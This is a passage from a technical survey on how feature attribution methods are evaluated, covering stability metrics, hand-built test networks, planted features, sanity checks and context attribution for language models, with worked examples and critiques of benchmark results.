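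Kiourti and colleagues tested OSR on pairs of networks, one trained well and one stopped after an epoch or two. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies were 83.9% and 56.9%. Ordinary sensitivity ranked Integrated Gradients last on the good network and fourth on the poor one, while OSR ranked all the methods in the same order on both. They take this as evidence that OSR measures the method, not how well the model was trained. Scale could also explain part of the agreement, because OSR uses absolute distances and a method with large scores will tend to look unstable on any network.

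Their logits are also not very close. The experiments set $\delta$ to 5. If the other logits stay the same, a fall of 5 in the predicted class's logit divides the odds of that class by about 148. The training loss printed in the paper even pushes the generator towards images whose logit falls by at least $\delta$.

The correct attribution can change even when the output doesn't. In the example, raising $x_2$ to 1.1 and lowering $x_1$ to 0.95 leaves the model's score at exactly 6, but the correct occlusion attribution moves from (4, 2, 2) to (3.8, 2.2, 2.2). OSR counts this change as instability. ROS penalizes it even more, because the output hasn't changed and the formula therefore divides by the tiny constant $\epsilon_{\min}$. Filtering by output removes clearly unfair comparisons, but it can't identify the changes that a faithful attribution has to make.

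The largest test of this kind is a benchmark of about 70,000 images by Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, or FASS. It alters each image in five ways: rotation by 15 degrees, a 20-pixel shift, higher brightness, Gaussian noise and strong JPEG compression. If the predicted class stays the same, it compares the attributions before and after. The FASS score is the average of three components:

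- *Structural similarity* compares local patterns in the two maps.
- *Rank correlation* compares the order of all the scores, rescaled so that 1 means the same order, 0.5 no relation and 0 the reverse order.
- *Top-100 overlap* is the number of values in both top-100 lists divided by the number in at least one of them.

The table shows the averages for ImageNet. GradientSHAP is a version of SHAP that uses gradients.

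| Method | Structural similarity | Rank correlation, rescaled | Top-100 overlap | FASS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

The components are more informative than the total. The 0.603 for Integrated Gradients corresponds to a rank correlation of only about 0.21 before rescaling, and few of the method's highest-scoring values remain among the highest after the image is changed.

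Grad-CAM's lead comes partly from its low resolution. On a typical convolutional network, it computes a 7 × 7 grid of values and enlarges it to 224 × 224 pixels, so each value covers a square 32 pixels wide. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that this grid absorbs small disturbances before they affect the ranking. The geometric changes add to the advantage because FASS compares the two maps at the same pixel positions, even though a faithful attribution should rotate with the photo. A detailed map that correctly followed the object would lose more points than a blurry one.

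LIME's score also combines the effects of dividing the altered photo into new segments and drawing random samples. Running LIME several times on the unaltered photo would show how much of the change in the explanation comes from the sampling.

Some of the reported numbers conflict. On average, across all networks and data sets, only 0.1% of images kept their predicted class after the shift, 0.8% after brightening and 1.0% after compression. The paper gives an average of 63.3% for ImageNet over all five changes, but the highest figures reported for each change on any network and data set (88.1% for rotation, 0.6% for the shift, 9.0% for brightness, 94.4% for noise and 11.7% for compression) average only 41%. The paper also gives 0.790 as Grad-CAM's lowest ImageNet stability score on any of the four networks, which is higher than its stated average of 0.722.

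Grad-CAM came first for every combination of network and data set, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the exact scores. If almost no images pass a filter, those that do are also an unusual group, and readers can learn little about other photos from their scores. FASS reports the share of images that pass, which at least lets readers see this problem.

### When the input stays the same

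A simple measure of the random variation in methods such as LIME and Kernel SHAP is the average rank correlation between all pairs of $m$ runs on the same input and model, which *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) uses for LIME:

$$\mathrm{Consistency}(x) = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{a<b} \rho_{\text{Spearman}}\big(\phi^{(a)}(x),\, \phi^{(b)}(x)\big)$$

The variation can affect what a reader concludes. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that the most important features could change from run to run even when the model was very confident in its prediction. Replacing the background data with a few cluster averages made the runs more alike, but it could also move the result far from the one based on the full data.

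Any comparison of explanations should allow for sampling noise, which a researcher could otherwise mistake for sensitivity to the input. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) first measures how much LIME and SHAP explanations vary when only the random seed changes. It then checks whether sorting numerical features into ranges changes the explanations more.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ask how much of a ranking survives the noise. They run a method 50 times on one input and estimate the distribution of each feature's score. The distance between the distributions $p$ and $q$ of two features depends on how much they overlap:

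$$d(p, q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p, q)}{\int \max(p, q)}$$

A distance of 1 means no overlap, and 0 means identical distributions. A ranking is *k-stable* if $k$ is the largest number of top features whose distances from each other all reach a chosen threshold. With a random forest on heart disease data, SHAP's $k$ was at least as high as LIME's for 74% of patients, and LIME's was at least as high as SHAP's for 36%. Ties count in both figures. On two of the other three data sets, SHAP barely varied and always had the higher $k$.

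A high $k$ means that the ranking is repeatable, but not necessarily correct. In the three-feature example, exact Shapley values are (4, 1, 1) in every run. Because $x_2$ and $x_3$ have the same score, their distance is 0 and $k$ is 2. The deliberately poor attribution, (1, 2, 3), has three distinct scores in every run, so its $k$ is 3, the maximum. The definition also doesn't compare the last feature in the group with the next one outside it. The $k$ of 2 for the exact Shapley values therefore suggests a reliable top two, although $x_2$ and $x_3$ are tied for second place.

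Sampling noise is often small compared with the differences between models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) ran two versions of SHAP repeatedly on the same input and model. The variance was 0.007 for Kernel SHAP and zero for TreeSHAP, which computes exact values for decision-tree models. The variance between different models was 0.145.

Retraining the same type of model can also change the result. In *RoSHAP*, Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a cancer classifier on three random splits of the same gene data. All three versions classified their test samples perfectly, but SHAP gave each a different top three genes. They propose refitting the model many times and favouring genes that score highly throughout. This suits a laboratory choosing which genes to study, but the resulting ranking describes a family of models. Each of the three SHAP rankings could be faithful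 to its own classifier.

### Guarantees of stability

Sampling a few neighbours can miss the one that changes the attribution most. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, therefore give guarantees for single pixels:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the image 100 times and compute an attribution for each copy.
2. In each attribution, mark the top $K$% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
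3. Certify a pixel if a statistical test shows that its mark would be the same in more than 75% of noisy copies. Otherwise, give no verdict.

With noise of standard deviation 0.15, a certified pixel keeps its mark for every change to the image with a length below 0.10. The guarantee has a confidence of 99.9% but covers a very small region. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.10 could alter one colour value by a tenth of its range, or all 150,528 values in the photo by about a fifteenth of one brightness step out of 255. The guarantee applies to the combined map of marks, not to the attribution that the method returns for the original photo.

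Among twelve methods, RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation had the best balance of certified pixels, faithfulness and ability to locate the right object. Integrated Gradients had almost no certified pixels when computed at the input. All methods did better when computed at the network's last spatial layer, where the maps are coarser. Plain gradients had an especially high share of certified pixels there because they produced nearly the same grid pattern every time, much like a constant attribution, but they located the right object no better than chance.

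Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) offer a different guarantee in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, and use "stability" in another sense. They keep the attribution fixed and check whether the model's prediction stays the same when they add more features to the selected ones. In one photo, the patches LIME selected were enough for the model to recognise a loggerhead turtle, but adding three more changed the prediction to "coral reef". The *stability rate* is the share of such additions, up to a set number of features, that leave the prediction unchanged.

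Testing $N$ random additions estimates this rate to within $\varepsilon$, with a chance of error of at most $\alpha$, if

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Estimating stability to within 0.1 at 95% confidence takes 185 additions, regardless of model size. Earlier certificates applied only to a smoothed version of the model, which averages predictions over randomly masked inputs. This certificate applies to the original model, so it is suitable for tests on a fixed model.

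On image classifiers, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, while on a text classifier the methods were hard to tell apart. The rate is closer to sufficiency than to the other metrics in this section, and it also depends on how the model handles masked inputs. A high rate doesn't guarantee that the selected features are relevant, because it is calculated by comparing each prediction with the one for those features alone. If the model predicts "wall" from a patch of background and keeps predicting it as more patches are added, the rate is high even though the full photo shows a turtle.

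## Can attributions be checked against a known answer?

We can see from the formula $4x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ that the attribution (1, 2, 3) is wrong. Large trained networks can't be read this way, so some researchers build test cases in which they know what the model uses. They write a network by hand, choose a model simple enough to read, or arrange the data or the model's connections so that only certain features can matter. But knowing how a model works doesn't always determine what its attribution should be. For example, reading the formula above isn't enough to choose between (4, 2, 2) and (4, 1, 1).

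### Networks written by hand

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set the weights of an image network by hand so that it counts coloured pixels. Each image has four patches of different colours on a nearly black background, and the network predicts the colour with the most pixels. The correct attributions follow from this design. Pixels of the winning colour support the prediction, pixels of the other three colours count against it, and the background has no effect.

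An F1 score measures how well each attribution matches the key. It combines the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels with the share of the relevant area that the attribution covers. A method fails if it scores below 0.5.

- Integrated Gradients and occlusion passed when the reference value was the true background colour, (20, 20, 20), but failed when it was pure black, (0, 0, 0).
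- LIME passed with two programs for dividing the image into segments and failed with a third.
- DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign.
- Grad-CAM passed on the pixels that support the prediction, after the researchers smoothed the key to allow for its coarse maps.

Zhang and colleagues added channels that disturb the count whenever a colour outside the design, such as pure black, appears. These channels imitate a trained network's erratic behaviour on out-of-distribution inputs, so the network also allows a direct check of the removal metrics. The researchers ranked eight methods by their F1 scores on the supporting pixels and again by each metric, with black as the fill colour. The table shows the rank correlation between the F1 ranking and each metric's ranking.

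| Metric | Network erratic on new colours | Network not erratic |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.65 | 0.81 |

These correlations are rough because they come from only eight methods. Still, insertion agrees poorly with the key even when the network ignores new colours, so out-of-distribution inputs can't fully explain the disagreement.

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, took their approach from software engineering, where a unit test checks one small piece of behaviour. Most of their hand-written networks take ten features and do one thing each. One adds up weighted features, which every method handled well. The table shows the mean squared error for four harder behaviours, where lower is better:

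- *Conflict*: one feature cancels the effect of another.
- *Interaction*: a yes/no feature sets the weight of a numerical one.
- *Meaningful zero*: the output changes when a feature is 0.
- *AND*: the output is "true" only if every feature is.

| Method | Conflict | Interaction | Meaningful zero | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 0.094 |
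| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.355 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.064 |

Some of these errors come from the answer key. Suppose one feature adds 3 points and another cancels them. The key removes the cancelling feature first, so it assigns −3 to that feature and +3 to the other. Shapley values average over both orders and give −1.5 and +1.5, so they would count as wrong even if computed exactly. In the interaction test, the key removes the numerical feature first and gives it the whole joint effect, while Shapley values split the effect between the two features. The network's workings are known in both cases, but how to divide a joint effect is still a matter of convention.

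The answer key for meaningful zeros conflicts with the purpose of the test. Lee and colleagues want methods to credit a zero that matters, such as a patient's heart rate of 0. But the key scores a feature by how the output changes when that feature is set to a reference value of 0. A feature that is already 0 doesn't change, so its "correct" score is 0.

Other errors do indicate faults in the methods. Kernel SHAP and Shapley value sampling estimate the same quantity when they use the same reference, so the gap between 0.470 and 0.055 must come from the quality of the estimates. Lee and colleagues blame Kernel SHAP's linear model, but given enough samples, that model recovers the Shapley values.

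The most useful result was a discrepancy between Captum, a popular library of attribution methods, and the original DeepLIFT paper. In one test, some features add the same amount to the logit of every class, so they can't affect the probabilities and should get a score of 0. On the hand-written network, every method gave them 0 except DeepLIFT, whose error was 62.9. The DeepLIFT paper recommends explaining the logits and then normalising the scores, but Captum normalised them only when explaining probabilities. Explaining the logits instead reduced the error to 0.991, and adding the normalisation reduced it to 0. This test doesn't depend on a choice of convention, because all of these methods should give no credit to a feature that has no effect.

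### Coefficients as the answer

A logistic regression model has one coefficient per feature, and Agarwal and colleagues use these coefficients as the known answer in OpenXAI. On home-equity loan data, attributions from plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients each had a rank correlation of 1 with the coefficients. The correlation was 0.946 for LIME and 0.291 for both SHAP and gradient times input.

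The perfect scores follow from algebra, because the gradient of a logistic regression is its list of coefficients multiplied by a single number. OpenXAI also ran Integrated Gradients without its final step, which multiplies each feature's average gradient by the feature's distance from the reference, so the method returned only the average gradients. With that step and a reference of zero, Integrated Gradients would rank the features exactly as gradient times input does and would also score 0.291.

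The low scores have a similar cause, because a feature's coefficient is not its contribution. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) explains the difference for a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i$. Relative to zero, a feature contributes $\beta_i x_i$. Its Shapley value, measured against the average prediction, is $\beta_i x_i - \beta_i\,\mathbb{E}[X_i]$. For example, if the score is $3a + b$, the input has $a = 1$ and $b = 5$, and the data averages are 1 and 2, then $a$ and $b$ have coefficients of 3 and 1, contributions relative to zero of 3 and 5, and Shapley values of 0 and 3.

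| What the number measures | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Change in score per unit (the coefficient) | 3 | 1 |
| Contribution relative to zero | 3 | 5 |
| Contribution relative to the average | 0 | 3 |

All three rows are correct, but only the first ranks $a$ above $b$. Methods that measure sensitivity therefore score better against OpenXAI's key than methods that measure contributions, much as they do on its PGI metric.

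Koenen and Wright tested both kinds of answer on neural networks trained on simulated data, and found that which methods did well depended on which answer they used. They first correlated each feature's attributions with its true contributions across 1,000 test cases. Gradients did badly, with correlations around zero for numerical features. This is inevitable for a linear effect, because the true gradient is the same in every case while the contribution varies. Integrated Gradients with average values as the reference did well, as did methods based on Shapley values. In another simulation, only ten of the 20 features mattered, and the researchers checked whether each method ranked those ten highest. Gradients were nearly perfect on this test for linear effects, while Integrated Gradients had marked weaknesses.

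These simulations use the formula that generated the data as the known answer, but a trained network may not have learned that formula. Agarwal and colleagues try to address this with artificial data in well-separated clusters of independent features, and they offer a proof that the most accurate model will rely on the intended features. But the proof covers only the best possible model, and their neural network reached 90.3% accuracy on this data. Accuracy also depends only on the predicted labels, and two models can label every point identically while their scores weight the features differently.

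### Planted features

*Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) uses *glass box* for a hand-written network and *grey box* for a trained network whose data guarantee that it uses certain cues. Grey boxes are closer to the models people use, but the guarantee is hard to get.

A common approach is to plant a cue, such as a background that always matches the label, and expect attributions to highlight it. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects into scenes and compared how much the objects should matter to different classifiers. But a model with two good cues can use either. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on two images, each with one object in the centre and one near the edge. It classified both images correctly, and was still right every time when shown only the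 edge objects, but did no better than chance with only the central ones. An answer key that listed both objects would have been wrong. Although the data set was tiny, the result shows that perfect accuracy doesn't prove that a model uses every planted cue.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, avoid much of this problem by destroying the original cues first:

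1. Take photos of two similar bird species and give each photo a random label, so that the bird no longer says anything about the label.
2. Alter the photos with one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark, and leave the others unchanged.
3. Train a network and keep it only if its test accuracy exceeds 95%.
4. Measure how much of the attribution falls inside the region that the alteration affects.

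Without the alteration, no network could expect more than 50%. More generally, if each label keeps its original value with probability $r$ and otherwise flips, the limit is the larger of $r$ and $1-r$. A network far above the limit must be using the planted feature. For the region $F$, the share of attribution is

$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i} |\phi_i|}$$

Of 100 networks, 70 passed the accuracy threshold. Zhou and colleagues expected a correct method to give the region close to 100% of the attribution, but none of the five methods they tested did so consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. Scores spread evenly over the image would have given 40%. The methods often detected a watermark better than its absence. A network can equally use a missing watermark to predict the other label, so the region has to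 include the place where a watermark could have been.

In a similar test on text, they gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews with one label and to "a" in the rest. The networks were over 97% accurate, but across 11 training runs only 10.3% of their attention weight fell on articles, which made up 7.9% of the words.

But expecting a share of 100% is too strict. High accuracy means that other pixels rarely change the predicted label, but they can still move the score a little. Suppose the watermark contributes 10 points, while 500 other pixels add 0.01 each and another 500 subtract 0.01 each. Their net effect is zero, but their absolute values sum to 10, so a perfectly faithful attribution has a share of only 50%. A low share can therefore reflect many tiny real effects as well as errors by the method. The test also can't check whether the attribution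 is correct inside the region. If the network uses only one letter of the watermark, a map that highlights a different letter can still have a share of 100%.

### Images with disconnected regions

A *localisation score* measures how much of an attribution falls inside boxes that people have drawn around objects, so it tests agreement with the annotators more than faithfulness. A newer version, the *grid pointing game*, needs no boxes. It combines photos of different classes into a grid and explains the score for one of the classes. If the grid has $m$ photos and $P_i$ is the sum of all positive attributions in photo $i$, the score for that photo is

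$$L_i = \frac{P_i}{P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_m}$$

In a 2 × 2 grid, a perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores ¼. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, point out that this test can penalize a correct attribution. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, features of one dog can raise the model's score for the other breed, so an attribution that highlights both dogs may be right.

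In their remedy, *DiFull*, the network processes each photo in the grid separately and gives each its own classification output. The other three photos can't affect that output, so any attribution to them is wrong. Rao and colleagues also put photos of the same class in two opposite corners, which exposes methods that highlight everything resembling the class, whether or not it influenced the output.

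In one DiFull example, Grad-CAM highlighted a second butterfly that had no connection to the output. This happened because Grad-CAM gives each internal map one weight and applies it everywhere, including the disconnected parts. Passing DiFull is weak evidence in favour of plain gradients and occlusion. They can't fail it when applied to the pixels, because changing a disconnected pixel has no effect on the output. DiFull also doesn't test whether a method finds the right pixels within the connected photo, and the rewired network isn't quite the original model.

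Rao and colleagues found another source of unfair comparisons. People usually apply Grad-CAM to the last layer with spatial detail, so it explains only a small part of the network, while most gradient methods explain all of it. When the researchers applied the methods at the same layer, the differences between some of them nearly disappeared.

### Replacing the weights

A weaker check doesn't require a known answer. If an attribution describes what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replace the trained weights with random ones, starting with the last layer and working back to the first, and compare the new attribution with the original after each step. In another version, they randomise one layer at a time and keep the rest. The altered networks serve only as controls for evaluating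 attributions on the original, fixed model.

In the three-feature example, changing the weights from 4 and 2 to 1 and 5 gives the score $x_1 + 5x_2x_3$. The occlusion attribution changes from (4, 2, 2) to (1, 5, 5). A method that always returned (4, 1, 1) would fail the check, but one that returned new random numbers each time would pass. Passing therefore doesn't prove that a method is faithful.

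The original result drew attention because some popular methods failed. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM did not depend on the model's parameters. In a companion test, which compares the network with one trained on shuffled labels, the two methods did not depend on the training data either. Both had done well on other metrics.

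Later work questioned how to measure the change. Researchers have used rank correlation, structural similarity and Pearson correlation, which can give different results for the same maps. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses the layer-by-layer check and reports that its maps looked more similar to the originals by Pearson correlation than by rank correlation. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), rank correlation fell almost to zero as soon as the last layer was random and stayed there, so it couldn't distinguish a network with one random layer from a completely random one. The same paper notes that results depend on how the random weights are drawn.

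Some similarity is also legitimate. If a handwritten digit's background and the reference value are both 0, background pixels contribute nothing, whatever the weights are. Gradient times input therefore keeps roughly the outline of the digit even in a completely random network. Penalising this resemblance would be a mistake, because it comes from the image and the reference value.

The choice of task matters too. If a photo contains a single object, a trained network and a simple edge detector may both highlight it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the check's outcome depends on the data, and proposes images with two objects, such as a digit and a geometric shape. One network learns to name the digit, another learns to name the shape, and a third has random weights. A good attribution should highlight the digit for the first network and the shape for the second,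 and both maps should differ from the random network's. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed this revised check, so, according to the paper, it gives no reason to prefer either one. The original failure of guided backpropagation is therefore weaker evidence against it than it first seemed, although the revised check is also easier because a method only has to highlight the correct one of two well-separated objects.

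## How are attributions tested on text-generating models?

A language model generates a whole answer, rather than a single probability to explain as a classifier does. It generates the answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on the prompt and the tokens before it. Researchers can still test attributions on a fixed language model, but they first have to choose a score for the answer and decide which parts of the prompt count as features.

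### Which score stands for an answer?

Researchers mostly use one of three scores:

- The *probability of the next token* treats each step as a classification. It suits one-word answers such as "Positive".
- The *log-probability of a whole answer* measures how likely the original answer still is after a change to the prompt. The model doesn't write anything new.
- A *similarity score* requires a new answer. The model responds to the altered prompt, and a separate measure compares the result with the original.

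For an answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ and a prompt $x$, the log-probability is

$$s(x) = \log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and removing a passage from the prompt lowers the last probability to 0.01. The answer's log-probability falls by ln(0.5/0.01) = 3.9. Some papers divide this drop by the number of tokens, which gives 1.3. Dividing doesn't change the ranking of passages for one answer, but results are hard to compare across papers because only some do it. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses averages, and all its reported drops are below 1, while papers that use sums can report drops above 100.

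Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, compared log-probability with several similarity scores on a small summarisation model. They computed attributions with each score, then tested them by removing the top-ranked text and recording the change in one of three scores. In two of the three tests, attributions generally did best when computed with the same score the test used. Log-probability did well in all three, so they recommend it when the model provides it. Similarity scores are useful for commercial models that return only text.

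In a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, significantly more thought the summaries were better explained by attributions based on BERTScore, a similarity measure, than by attributions based on log-probability. This is evidence of plausibility, since the participants could not see what the model had used.

### What happens when text is removed?

The features may be tokens, sentences or retrieved passages. Deleting a word can break the grammar, and it also shifts the position of every later word. Deleting a sentence leaves the others grammatical but can change their meaning. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text that says John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie.

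Replacing a word's *embedding* (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model) with zeros keeps the other words in place, but the model was not trained on such inputs. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) instead edits the text so that the model predicts a different next word, while keeping the input similar to the training data.

### Soft perturbation and its correction

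Comprehensiveness and sufficiency remove or keep a fixed set of words, while *soft perturbation* uses the attribution scores as probabilities for removing or keeping. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) introduced the method for text classifiers, and *ReAGent* (2024) applied it to generative models. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in the resulting metrics and proposed a correction.

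The scores $\phi_i$ must lie between 0 and 1. To test sufficiency, each word keeps its embedding with probability $\phi_i$ and otherwise gets zeros. To test comprehensiveness, it keeps its embedding with probability $1-\phi_i$. The test then measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap:

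$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\, D_0 - D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}$$

$D_{\text{keep}}$ and $D_{\text{remove}}$ are the distances in the two tests, and $D_0$ is the distance when every embedding is zero. Higher scores are better for both metrics.

The flaw is that the average score determines how much text the test keeps. Suppose one method gives four words the scores (0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2) and another gives them the squares of those scores, (0.64, 0.16, 0.04, 0.04). The rankings are the same, but the sufficiency test keeps 1.6 words on average for the first method and only 0.88 for the second. The first method will tend to score higher simply because the model receives more of the text. The comprehensiveness test removes more text for the first method, which also tends to raise its score.

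Huang and Chan raise every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\phi_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of words. With $\pi = 0.4$, $\alpha$ is 1 for the first method and 1/2 for the second, and both get (0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2). The corrected metrics, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the curve.

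The table shows the effect on sufficiency for IMDb film reviews, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the fixed model. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention. Value Zeroing measures the effect of setting a token's internal representation to zero.

| Attribution | Words kept on average | Soft-NS (rank) | π-Soft-NS (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 (1) | 0.590 (3) |
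| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 (2) | 0.551 (8) |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 (3) | 0.585 (4) |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 (4) | 0.574 (5) |
| Plain gradients | 21 | 0.087 (4) | 0.568 (7) |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 (6) | 0.570 (6) |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 (7) | 0.603 (1) |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 (8) | 0.592 (2) |

Random scores ranked second before the correction and last after it, and the two methods that had kept the fewest words moved to the top. Any ranking based on the uncorrected metrics is therefore suspect unless the methods had similar average scores.

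Even after the correction, the result depends on how each method's raw scores are first mapped to the range from 0 to 1. For example, halving the first method's scores to (0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) keeps their order and proportions, but matching $\pi = 0.4$ now gives about (0.61, 0.42, 0.29, 0.29).

Huang and Chan ran the corrected metrics on Llama and Mistral-7B-Instruct, using three classification data sets and two that require longer answers. No method dominated on sufficiency. On Llama, seven methods averaged between 0.487 and 0.505, compared with 0.427 for random scores. Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models. It scored 0.919 on Llama, against 0.887 for DeepLIFT, and 0.520 against 0.517 on Mistral.

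There are several reasons to doubt that lead:

- On Llama it comes from one data set, the yes/no questions of BoolQ, where Grad-ELLM scored 2.398. All scores on the other four data sets were below 0.82. Without BoolQ, Value Zeroing (0.568), attention (0.567) and DeepLIFT (0.552) all have higher averages than Grad-ELLM (0.550).
- Huang and Chan chose how many of the model's layers Grad-ELLM uses separately for each model and data set, based on these same metrics.
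- When they held the model's attention weights at their original values during the test, Grad-ELLM fell from first to seventh of nine on Llama.

Random scores also beat every method on comprehensiveness for Mistral on SST2, a set of film-review sentences. The correction fixes an unfair comparison, but a high corrected score still doesn't prove faithfulness.

### Testing sentences and passages

Language models often answer from documents in the prompt. *Context attribution* is the task of finding which parts of those documents led to a given statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' ContextCite is essentially LIME applied to this task. It keeps or deletes each sentence with equal probability, gives all the altered contexts equal weight and fits a linear model to the logit of the original statement's probability. The fit favours solutions with mostly zero coefficients. This works because few sentences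 usually matter, and 32 altered contexts were enough even for a text of 98 sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate attributions in two ways. The *top-k log-probability drop* is the fall in the statement's log-probability after deleting the $k$ highest-scoring sentences. The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) tests whether the attribution predicts the effects of random deletions. For random sets $S$ of sentences that remain, it is the rank correlation between the statement's probability and the sum of the remaining sentences' scores:

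$$\mathrm{LDS}(\phi) = \rho_{\text{Spearman}}\Big(p(y \mid x_S),\ \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Big)$$

The ContextCite paper tested its method on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using two question-answering data sets and one of news summaries. With 32 altered contexts, ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradients, text similarity and deleting one sentence at a time. It was less accurate at predicting the effects of deleting single words, perhaps because an answer depends on many words that depend strongly on each other.

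LDS favours ContextCite because ContextCite fits its scores to the same kind of random deletions that LDS uses. A test with planted instructions provides more independent evidence. When an instruction hidden in a document changed the model's answer, ContextCite ranked that instruction as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared four methods on newer models. They added a metric based on correct answers instead of probabilities. It is the geometric mean of two shares of the accuracy gained from the documents: the share kept with only the top $k$ segments, and the share lost without them. The table shows their results for Qwen3-32B. The first two metrics use questions about Wikipedia articles, and the third uses cybersecurity questions with $k = 3$.

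| Method | LDS | Top-1 drop | Accuracy-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.90 | 40.89 | 0.38 |
| AttriBoT | 0.88 | 41.05 | 0.43 |
| TracLLM | 0.67 | 19.62 | 0.66 |
| TokenShapley | 0.46 | 6.46 | 0.45 |

AttriBoT approximates the effect of deleting one segment at a time, which the top-1 drop measures. Trinh and colleagues conclude that probability-based metrics give higher scores to methods built on the same deletions. TracLLM ranks first and ContextCite last on the accuracy-based score, but the change of data set may explain part of the reversal. Each cybersecurity question also came with only six segments, so the top three made up half of the context.

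### Reasoning traces and long outputs

Many current models write out intermediate steps before answering, so a sentence in the prompt can influence the answer through those steps. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that writes that a man was born in 1990, then states that he is 34. The age follows from the birth year, so if the first statement stays in place, deleting the source of the birth year may barely change the probability of the second statement.

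Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, try to trace this indirect influence. Their method, CAGE, sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these direct influences, the total influence is

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

Suppose the answer depends 20% on the first sentence of the prompt and 80% on an intermediate step, which itself depends entirely on the second sentence. Counting only direct influence gives the two sentences scores of 0.2 and 0, while CAGE also counts influence through the intermediate step and gives them 0.2 and 0.8.

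CAGE improved all 80 deletion scores in the main comparison, on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In a test on maths problems with irrelevant sentences added, it covered the original sentences better in 17 of 20 cases. That test is based on the assumption that every original sentence should get a roughly equal share of the attribution, but the model may rely on some sentences more than others.

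A fair comparison also requires every method to explain the same reasoning steps. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that reason about images, generates each reasoning trace once and then freezes it. All methods explain this text, and every test measures that text's likelihood. Because the trace is fixed, the tests can't show whether the model would have reasoned differently without part of the input.

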